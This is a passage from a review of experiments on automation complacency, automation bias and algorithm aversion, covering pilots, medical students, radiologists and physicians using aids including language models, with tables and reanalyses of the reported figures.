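Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people have some tendency towards complacency with a system, which depends on their personal attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. Someone with time to spare may check the gauges anyway, but someone with a heavy workload attends to the tasks that are not automated. The person then looks at the raw information less, or looks without taking it in. As long as the automation works, this does no harm and frees time for other tasks, so the person learns to do it more. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", a term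 from safety research for what happens when people repeatedly skip a precaution and come to no harm. When the automation fails, the person makes an omission or commission error.

This explains why participants in 1993 caught nearly everything when they had only gauges to watch, and why a change in the aid's reliability kept people alert. Eye-tracking evidence also supports this explanation. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a conflict-detection aid that failed to warn of one conflict. The controllers were worse at detecting this conflict than when they worked without the aid, and poor detection was associated with fewer looks at the radar display.

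The account also helps explain why expertise offers little protection. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. An expert has more skill at every task but still cannot look at two displays at once. (Training that exposes people to failures is a different matter from practice with a system that works.)

The account is hard to falsify because it lets personal, situational and technical factors all interact, with feedback between them, and gives no equation for how much monitoring should fall when workload rises by a given amount. The link between workload and monitoring is well supported. The claim that complacency and automation bias share a mechanism is less well supported, because a person can look at all the relevant information and still give the recommendation too much weight.

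### When monitoring less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in the early 2000s that an operator who misses a failure is not necessarily complacent. Even someone who divides attention perfectly among several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs.

Thackray and Touchstone's students show how a fair accounting might go. Their aid cost them 14 seconds on the first conflict it missed and about 2 seconds on the last. But when it gave an alert, they located the aircraft in 6.6 seconds on average, whereas unaided students took about 20 seconds to spot such a pair in the first hour and 30 in the second. Across two hours the aid saved far more time than it cost. (In a real control room the accounting would also have to include the chance that a missed conflict ends in a collision.)

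To show complacency, researchers would need to record how often people look at the automated task and show that they look less often than they should. How often they should look depends on how often the aid fails, how long a failure stays visible, how serious a missed failure is, and how much each look harms performance on the other tasks. Whether people catch a failure is weak evidence of how attentive they are, since careless people can catch one by luck and even attentive people miss some.

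Few experiments meet this test. Nasrin Bagheri and Greg Jamieson (2004) partly met it by repeating the 1993 design while recording eye movements. Participants again did poorly at catching failures when the aid's reliability was constantly high, and telling them how often the aid caught malfunctions did not improve their detection. Eye movements show how often people looked, but to decide how often they should have looked, researchers also need to know how much a missed malfunction matters compared with a few seconds of poor tracking. A simulator session gives no natural basis for that comparison.

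The 1993 results are hard to explain as sensible monitoring. The 33% detection rate is an average over people whose aid consistently caught 88% of malfunctions and people whose aid consistently caught about half. If the two groups were the same size, those with the bad aid could have averaged at most 66%, even if those with the good aid caught nothing. People whose aid varied in reliability caught 82%, although their aid was better on average than the constantly bad one. A supervisor following the checking rule would watch the constantly bad aid most closely, because missing almost half of all malfunctions is a stronger reason to keep checking than varying reliability is.

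A recent experiment separates people's caution about reporting a failure from their ability to detect one. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was 75% or 90% reliable at first. In some scenarios, its reliability then dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants were asked to press a button when they thought it had got worse. They checked each of the aid's verdicts, so the experiment tested whether they noticed a trend rather than where they directed their attention.

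After 100 cases, the aid's reliability had to drop by about 4.6 points for a participant to have an even chance of reporting a failure if it had started at 90%, compared with 2.5 points if it had started at 75%. This looks like complacency about the better aid. But the model that Tan and colleagues fitted also gives the chance that a typical participant would report a failure when nothing had changed:

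| Drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the better aid were slower to report a drop in its accuracy, but they also made far fewer false reports, and they distinguished a real drop from no drop at least as well. Some of this advantage arises because the same drop produces a larger proportional increase in errors when the aid is more accurate. A fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth, so the first should be easier to notice. Whether people with the better aid were too cautious depends on how harmful a false report is compared with a late one, which the experiment did not specify.

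## Experiments in which the recommendation is wrong

A person who misses an aid's failure while steering a simulated aircraft may have been looking elsewhere. In other experiments, people get a single case, the information they need to judge it, and a wrong recommendation. Researchers then count how often they act on the recommendation.

### Why these experiments need three conditions

Suppose 60% of doctors settle on a wrong diagnosis after a computer suggests it. The suggestion may have misled them, or the case may be so hard that most would have got it wrong anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare these doctors with others who see the same case without advice. They also need a group who see it with correct advice, because the system may help doctors far more often than it misleads them.

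In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees under three conditions. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to enter orders for nine fictional patients. One order for each patient was dangerous, such as a drug that the patient's condition ruled out. The system gave no alerts for three patients, flagged only the dangerous order for another three, and flagged a safe order instead of the dangerous one for the remaining three. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time and were told to double-check alerts against it because alerts were occasionally wrong.

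| Alerts | Dangerous orders missed | Safe medicines withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Right | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The wrong alerts account for only some of the missed orders in the bottom row. Students missed 49% with no alerts at all, so the wrong alerts added about 29 percentage points. Comparing only right alerts with wrong ones would overstate the harm, because 41 of the 70 points between them are help that the right alerts gave, which students would also have lacked without the system.

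For every patient in the wrong-alert condition, the system both gave a false alert and missed a dangerous order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two faults. A student who had dealt with the false alert may have assumed the patient had no other problem and stopped looking. A system that missed the dangerous order without also giving a false alert might have done less harm.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

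The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s. In 1999, they and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on target while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to respond to a hundred events by pressing a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong, and that they could always trust the map and gauges.

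Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Skitka gives no unaided comparison for these commission errors, reasoning that students without the aid had no instruction to follow. But people can do the wrong thing unprompted, as the medical students did when they withheld 7% of safe medicines without any alert.

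The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. The students guessed about 82% for each on average, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. But students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

People could make these errors because they don't look at the gauges, or because they look and believe the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other engine failing. Each student made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had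 not checked the gauges.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the written exercise also removed the joystick, the clock and the need to find the information. Lyell and colleagues cite other experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, but still followed it. Each explanation is probably true of some people, and this affects which remedies can work, because a reminder to check the gauges can't help someone who has just checked them without taking in what they show.

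In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this training did not reduce omission errors.

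Professional pilots were also vulnerable. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, fly scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the crew-alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of an engine fire.

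In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They therefore did not share the view that could be used to defend them, that ignoring a real fire is much worse than shutting down a healthy engine. Their answers also differed from what they had done, so studies that ask people what they would do with a recommendation, instead of watching them, may not show how people actually behave.

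The fire-message result has no comparison with pilots who lacked the automation. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made such a comparison. In that study, 75% of crews with an automatic-sensing checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a paper checklist.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most widely cited experiment with professionals doing their own kind of work. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

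The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The group sizes come from the press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted to match the 40 test mammograms, of which 28 had right suggestions and 12 had wrong ones.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Combined |
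|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they rejected or changed about a fifth of the correct suggestions and fixed few of the wrong ones. Only the very experienced group, which had five people, scored slightly higher.

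Because the experiment compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, rather than with and without suggestions, it can't show how many of the wrong ratings the radiologists would have given on their own. Some of the evidence does point to the suggestions as a cause of error. When the supposed AI proposed too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists' ratings shifted towards it significantly more than those of either of the other two groups.

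*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram readings with and without AI, using mistakes that a commercial system had actually made. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the system had got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women it flagged.

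For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. For healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, although simply deferring to the AI would have lowered that share.

One possible reason is that the system gives each area it marks a suspicion score, and a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did so when they were shown the AI's marks, which had scores of 35% or less.

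The readers may also have become more reluctant to call anyone back for tests by the second round, for reasons unrelated to the AI. This would have both lowered the detection rate and raised the clearance rate, and the study can't rule it out because everyone read without AI first. Eye tracking gives only weak support to the idea that the AI reduced their attention. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference compared with the 32-point fall in detection.

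### Doctors with advice from language models

A language model can recommend a diagnosis in fluent prose, with reasons, whereas older aids gave a warning light or a category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested what happens when such advice is wrong. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had received 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or use ordinary reference sources. Half could see the model's unmodified recommendations, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

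Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with the errors.

If these averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

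However, the trial had no group without advice. Physicians given a flawed recommendation were exposed to an error and also lacked the good recommendation that the other group had. In the prescribing experiment, more than half of the gap between results with right and wrong alerts came from losing the help of a right alert. The trial therefore shows that the quality of advice affects trained physicians a good deal even when they are free to ignore it, but it does not show that flawed advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

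Stronger evidence on that point comes from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, summarises. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline. Right advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely. (This presumably refers to the odds, since accuracy can't rise tenfold from any baseline above 10%.)

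Lyell and colleagues also describe an experiment by Goddard and others in which general practitioners decided what they would prescribe for a series of patients, and some changed a correct choice to an incorrect one after receiving wrong advice. These changes are hard to attribute to anything other than the advice, because each doctor's first answer shows what they chose before seeing it.

Doctors can also distrust wrong advice without making better diagnoses. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) examined physicians' successive attempts to diagnose rare blood diseases. When a model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. Yet the physicians tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still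 has to find the right one, which is particularly hard when the disease is rare. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an estimated odds ratio of 46 and a 95% interval from 6 to almost 5,900. The result also combines answers that failed to improve with answers that got worse, and only the second group shows that the model did harm.

### What makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation

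Three systematic reviews of automation bias differ on its main cause. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, covered 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants, and summarised two earlier reviews of older computer aids. According to Romeo and Conti, Goddard and colleagues (2012) considered a general disposition to trust the most important influence, while Lyell and Coiera (2017) put more weight on cognitive load, especially the difficulty of verifying that the automation is right.

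Excessive trust in a system's accuracy is at best part of the reason people follow its wrong recommendations. If it were the main reason, warning people that the system errs should help. But Skitka's students already believed that their aid erred more often than it did, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The instructions in the prescribing experiment also included a warning, yet students withheld 64% of the safe medicines that had a false alert. The effort of checking seems at least as important, though in both experiments checking took only a glance at a gauge or a click on a reference.

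The reviews also differ on multitasking. According to Lyell and colleagues, the prevailing view in human factors research is that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. This fits the experiments in which people monitored gauges well until they also had to steer. But health care studies have found automation bias in people with a single task, and Lyell and Coiera concluded that load matters more than the number of tasks. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its needle is in the red zone, but a radiologist whose only task is to read a mammogram may still find the AI's rating hard to verify.

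Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, so it is harder to tell from their review whether a factor such as workload affects how much people check or how they weigh what they find.

Goddard and colleagues' review lists task complexity, workload and time pressure among the factors that increase reliance on automation. In the prescribing experiment, complex patients came with 17 pieces of information instead of six, and with eight medicines to order instead of three. Students accepted wrong advice about equally often for complex and simple patients, and interrupting them with a dose calculation made no significant difference either. But without alerts, students missed 48% of the dangerous orders for the complex patients and 46% for the simple ones. The extra information had hardly made the errors harder to find, so this was a weak test of whether difficulty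 increases reliance.

Experience reduces automation bias in some tasks. Dratsch and colleagues found this among radiologists, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. Goddard and colleagues also concluded that experience may reduce overreliance without eliminating it. In studies of pilots, however, Mosier and others found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One explanation is that a senior radiologist can often form an independent opinion of the image and compare it with the suggestion, whereas a senior pilot is no better placed than a junior one to notice a missing alert and may have spent more years without needing to watch for one.

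That last idea, that people become dependent on an aid through long use, is plausible, but these experiments barely test it. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, but every radiologist saw them, so the results can't show how much they contributed. Ten suggestions are also too few to represent years of use.

Training in AI may also reduce automation bias, and Romeo and Conti include AI literacy among the factors that affect it. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had such training and were still vulnerable. But the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with, so the training may have helped considerably. Romeo and Conti also found that explanations of the AI's output often fail to improve decisions.

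### From planted errors to net benefit

Researchers plant errors at rates that would be alarming in most diagnostic systems. The aid in Skitka's first experiment was wrong at 12 of 100 events, and the supposed AI in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study was wrong on 12 of 40 images. ChatGPT's altered advice was wrong on three of six cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography study's figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

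A high error rate in an experiment can distort the results in either direction. People have many chances to notice the system's mistakes and become wary, so they may accept fewer of the wrong recommendations than they would if errors were rare. The high error rate also makes the total damage look much larger than it would be in use. These experiments estimate how people respond to a wrong recommendation, but a hospital or airline also needs to know how often recommendations are wrong.

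Suppose a system is right with probability r. When it is right, it raises people's accuracy by G compared with working alone, and when it is wrong it lowers their accuracy by H. It helps overall if

r × G > (1 − r) × H

so the break-even reliability is H / (G + H). For dangerous orders in the prescribing experiment, G was 41 points and H was 29, which puts the break-even at about 41%. Alerts that caught only half of the dangerous orders would still have reduced the number that students missed. (This leaves out the harm from false alerts.)

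For Skitka's students the break-even is much higher. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with it responded correctly 94% of the time and students without it 82%. On the 12 that it got wrong, students with it responded correctly 47% of the time and students without it about 99%. These rates give a break-even of about 80%. The aid was right 88% of the time, so it helped overall. Students got 88.7 of the 100 events right with it and 83.7 without it. If the aid had been right only 75% of the time and students had treated it the same way, it would have hurt their performance.

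The two break-evens differ mainly because the cockpit students could handle nearly all of the planted errors on their own, while the medical students missed half of the dangerous orders. Planting errors that an unaided person would almost always catch therefore makes H large and the system appear more harmful. If a deployed system tends to fail on cases that people also find difficult, H will be smaller in practice than in an experiment with obvious errors.

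Readers working unaided found 71% of the cancers that the commercial mammography system itself missed. Suppose the system misses 10% of cancers in practice, and each miss lowers the readers' detection rate by the 32 points that Taib and colleagues measured. These misses would lower overall detection by 3.2 points, which the system would offset if it raised detection of the other 90% by 3.6 points. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a study of another commercial system, found a net gain in accuracy among 12 radiologists who read 150 screening mammograms with and without the AI. Their AUC, a measure of how well readers separate cancers from healthy cases, was 4% higher with the AI, according to Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, but their sensitivity and specificity did not differ.

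The gain from right advice can also be small if people make little use of it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. When G is close to zero, even a very reliable system can do more harm than good, because its right answers hardly help people and its occasional errors still mislead them.

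## Experiments on giving up an algorithm after it errs

In the experiments on automation bias, people mostly did not know which recommendations were wrong, and they followed many of the wrong ones. In experiments on algorithm aversion, researchers first show people how far off an algorithm's past forecasts were, then ask whether they want to use it for the next ones.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

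The best-known experiments of this kind are the five that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their algorithm was a statistical model, a formula fitted to past data. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class.

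Before the paid forecasts, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answers. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their pay for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Studies 3a and 3b used another task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, and paid for a single forecast. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people online, because Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some earlier studies and wanted to rule out chance. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, give the number of people in each group who chose the model:

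| What people saw first | Chose the model, Study 1 (students) | Chose the model, Study 3b (airlines) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model make forecasts reduced the share of people who chose it by about 40 percentage points in Study 1 and about 15 in Study 3b. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly affect people's choices in either study.

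The model was more accurate than people throughout. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in rankings of states. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, though in Study 3a this difference could be due to chance.

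In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Again, seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. That attachment does seem to matter, since people bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles of the correct answer was good enough to earn the dollar. Under this rule, participants were no less confident in the model but more confident in themselves.

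### Was the loss of confidence excessive?

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their studies the model's mistakes were actually smaller than the human's, which makes the asymmetry more striking. On a five-point scale, seeing the model make forecasts lowered confidence in it by about 0.5 points in Study 1, 0.2 in Study 3a, 0.3 in Study 3b and 0.4 in Study 4. Seeing the human make forecasts lowered confidence in the human by at most 0.2 points, and significantly only in Study 4.

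It is less clear that people became too pessimistic about the model. In Study 1 its forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' forecasts by 27. If the students' true percentiles were spread evenly, someone who answered 50 every time would have been off by 25, so the model was barely better than that. Only about 18% of its forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth, so a participant who watched 15 of them typically saw about 12 that missed by more than that.

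After the paid forecasts, participants in Study 1 estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles:

| What people saw first | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model err made people's estimates of it more accurate, though still too generous. People who had seen only the model's forecasts thought they would do slightly better themselves, so betting on themselves was reasonable given that belief. Their mistake was to overrate their own forecasts, which they had never seen tested.

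The choices of the group that saw both are harder to explain. On average, they thought the model was more accurate than they were, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human. Perhaps they simply preferred to rely on their own judgement, which cost them little. In Study 1, people who chose themselves gave up an average of 40 cents of a possible $10 bonus.

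### Why another set of experiments found the opposite

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Half were told that the figure came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The mean weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess (0) towards the advice (1), was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. It was also higher with the algorithm label when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result,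 and on average they expected people to give more weight to the advice labelled as human.

Three differences in design could explain the conflict with the 2015 studies. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm err, compared it with other people instead of with themselves, and adjusted an estimate instead of making one all-or-nothing choice.

Whether people had seen the algorithm make errors best explains why the two papers' results differ. In the 2015 studies, too, most people who had not seen the model make forecasts chose to use it. Logg and colleagues reran that control condition with the airline task, and 66% chose the algorithm's forecasts over their own. They see no contradiction between the two papers, and point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, which it did not find.

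In the same experiment, 88% chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate. Changing the alternative therefore changed the share who chose the algorithm by 22 points. This large effect can't explain why fewer people chose the model after seeing it err, because that drop also appeared in Study 4, where participants chose between the model and a stranger.

Results also depend on whether people adjust an estimate or make a single choice. Giving an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 counts as appreciation if human advice gets 0.30, but someone who does so has still stayed closer to their own guess than to the algorithm's, and might well choose their own if they had to pick one. A single choice also magnifies small changes in confidence, since a person who goes from slightly favouring the model to slightly favouring themselves switches completely. But asking for a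 choice does not by itself produce aversion. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose advice to see, 75% picked the algorithm over another participant.

People can also give an algorithm more weight than a person and still underuse it. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice combined the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. A participant aiming for accuracy should have adopted the algorithm's advice almost entirely and moved about halfway towards the person's. On a scale where 1 means adopting the advice entirely, participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. Their shortfall was therefore larger for the algorithm.

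Experts may respond differently. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, which suggests that they resisted advice in general. When both groups received advice labelled as algorithmic, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish full algorithm aversion from a "softer" form, in which people prefer the human without clear evidence about which is better. Logg and colleagues' results are evidence against the softer form, at least for estimates and forecasts. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found evidence against it. People judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and they did not favour answers attributed to human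 economists over those attributed to AI chatbots.

### Explanations for the extra penalty

Antoniou divides possible causes into beliefs, such as thinking the algorithm is less able, and preferences, meaning a dislike of using it even when it is equally able. Most of the proposed explanations concern beliefs.

One explanation is that people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and react badly when they are not. Expectations were high in Study 3b, where the control group guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. But *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two forecasting experiments in which people turned away from an AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, not when it was larger than they expected from the AI. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error shrank or the human's grew. This fits the people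 in Study 1 who saw only the model and concluded that they could beat it. It may also help explain why the drop was smaller in Study 3b, where the model's advantage was much larger, although the two studies also differed in their participants and payment.

By contrast, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites 2021 work by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in erring algorithms faster than in erring humans, regardless of how serious the error was. Both findings could be right, since a person may trust an algorithm less after any error but still use it if the alternative is clearly worse.

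Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed in 2020 that people become less sensitive to each extra unit of error as errors grow. Suppose the pain of a miss is the square root of its size. A forecaster who always misses by 9 then causes a pain of 3 each time. A second forecaster, who is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 otherwise, causes an average pain of 2.5. People who feel this way would choose the second forecaster, even though the average error is 12.5 rather than 9. This could explain a preference for human judgement only among people who think the human is more likely than the model to be exactly right. Participants in Study 3b thought the model was more likely to be exactly right, whatever they had seen.

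People may also assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice partly for this reason, and that stressing an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the avoidance. The participants in 2015 also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Humans do learn better than a fixed formula, and for many jobs that would be a sensible reason to prefer them. It was a poor reason in Study 1, because nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so had little chance to improve.

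Betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, is one of the preferences. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) treat it as a reason people refuse expert advice and ask whether replacing a human expert with an algorithm weakens it. If people don't feel betrayed by software, an algorithm's error should drive away fewer of them than a human expert's. The 2015 pattern was the reverse, so betrayal aversion could at most offset the other causes.

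The response can also depend on what the algorithm recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of people who assess investments professionally. An AI's advice not to invest significantly changed their evaluations, but its advice to invest did not. The professionals thought that an AI could apply explicit criteria, which are enough to rule an investment out, but doubted that it had the tacit knowledge needed to approve one. When it advised them to invest, they reassessed the investment themselves. They did not show this asymmetry with human advice. They were reacting to the kind of judgement involved rather than to a past error, and measuring only their average reliance on the AI would miss the pattern. If the AI is equally good at both kinds of recommendation, professionals who respond this way will turn down too many good investments.

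### After a single error

Participants in the 2015 studies saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong to some degree, and then made one choice that they could not revisit. The studies therefore can't show how the first error affected participants, or whether those who rejected the algorithm would have returned to it, although they are often summed up as showing that people abandon an algorithm after one mistake.

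In a 2023 conference paper, *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller tested the effect of a single bad forecast. Eighty-seven people forecast a river's water level over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each round they saw advice labelled as coming from an "algorithm" or an "expert", could revise their forecast, and then learned the true level. The advice was the same under both labels. It was badly wrong in the first round, when following it cost 30% of a participant's starting money, and good in the other nine.

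After the bad forecast, the weight people gave the algorithm did not fall detectably more than the weight they gave the expert. With controls for age, gender and initial expectations, it fell by an estimated 0.08 more, with a margin of error from about 0.33 more to about 0.18 less. Since the average weight was only 0.36, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight on the algorithm rose by about 0.3 more than the weight on the expert, but this difference was significant at the 5% level only after controlling for initial expectations. The screen showed the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so participants had good reason to treat the first forecast as a fluke.

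In experiments with generative AI, reliance also falls gradually as errors increase. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

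If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, each use would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. People bid well below that value for the best tool, but cut their bids by only 6 cents as the value fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted that they could match the success rate they had seen. No group saw a flawless tool, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first error, but people who had just seen an error were still willing to pay. Bids were not significantly lower after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, although Anthis and colleagues had expected mistakes on easy tasks to be more damaging.

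*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) repeats the comparison between algorithm and human with a conversational adviser. People discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with either the language model GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, and people learned the correct one after each conversation. Some advisers were right on all of the first four questions and others on only two. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time.

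| Adviser | Persuaded people on the fifth question after 4 right | After 2 right, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

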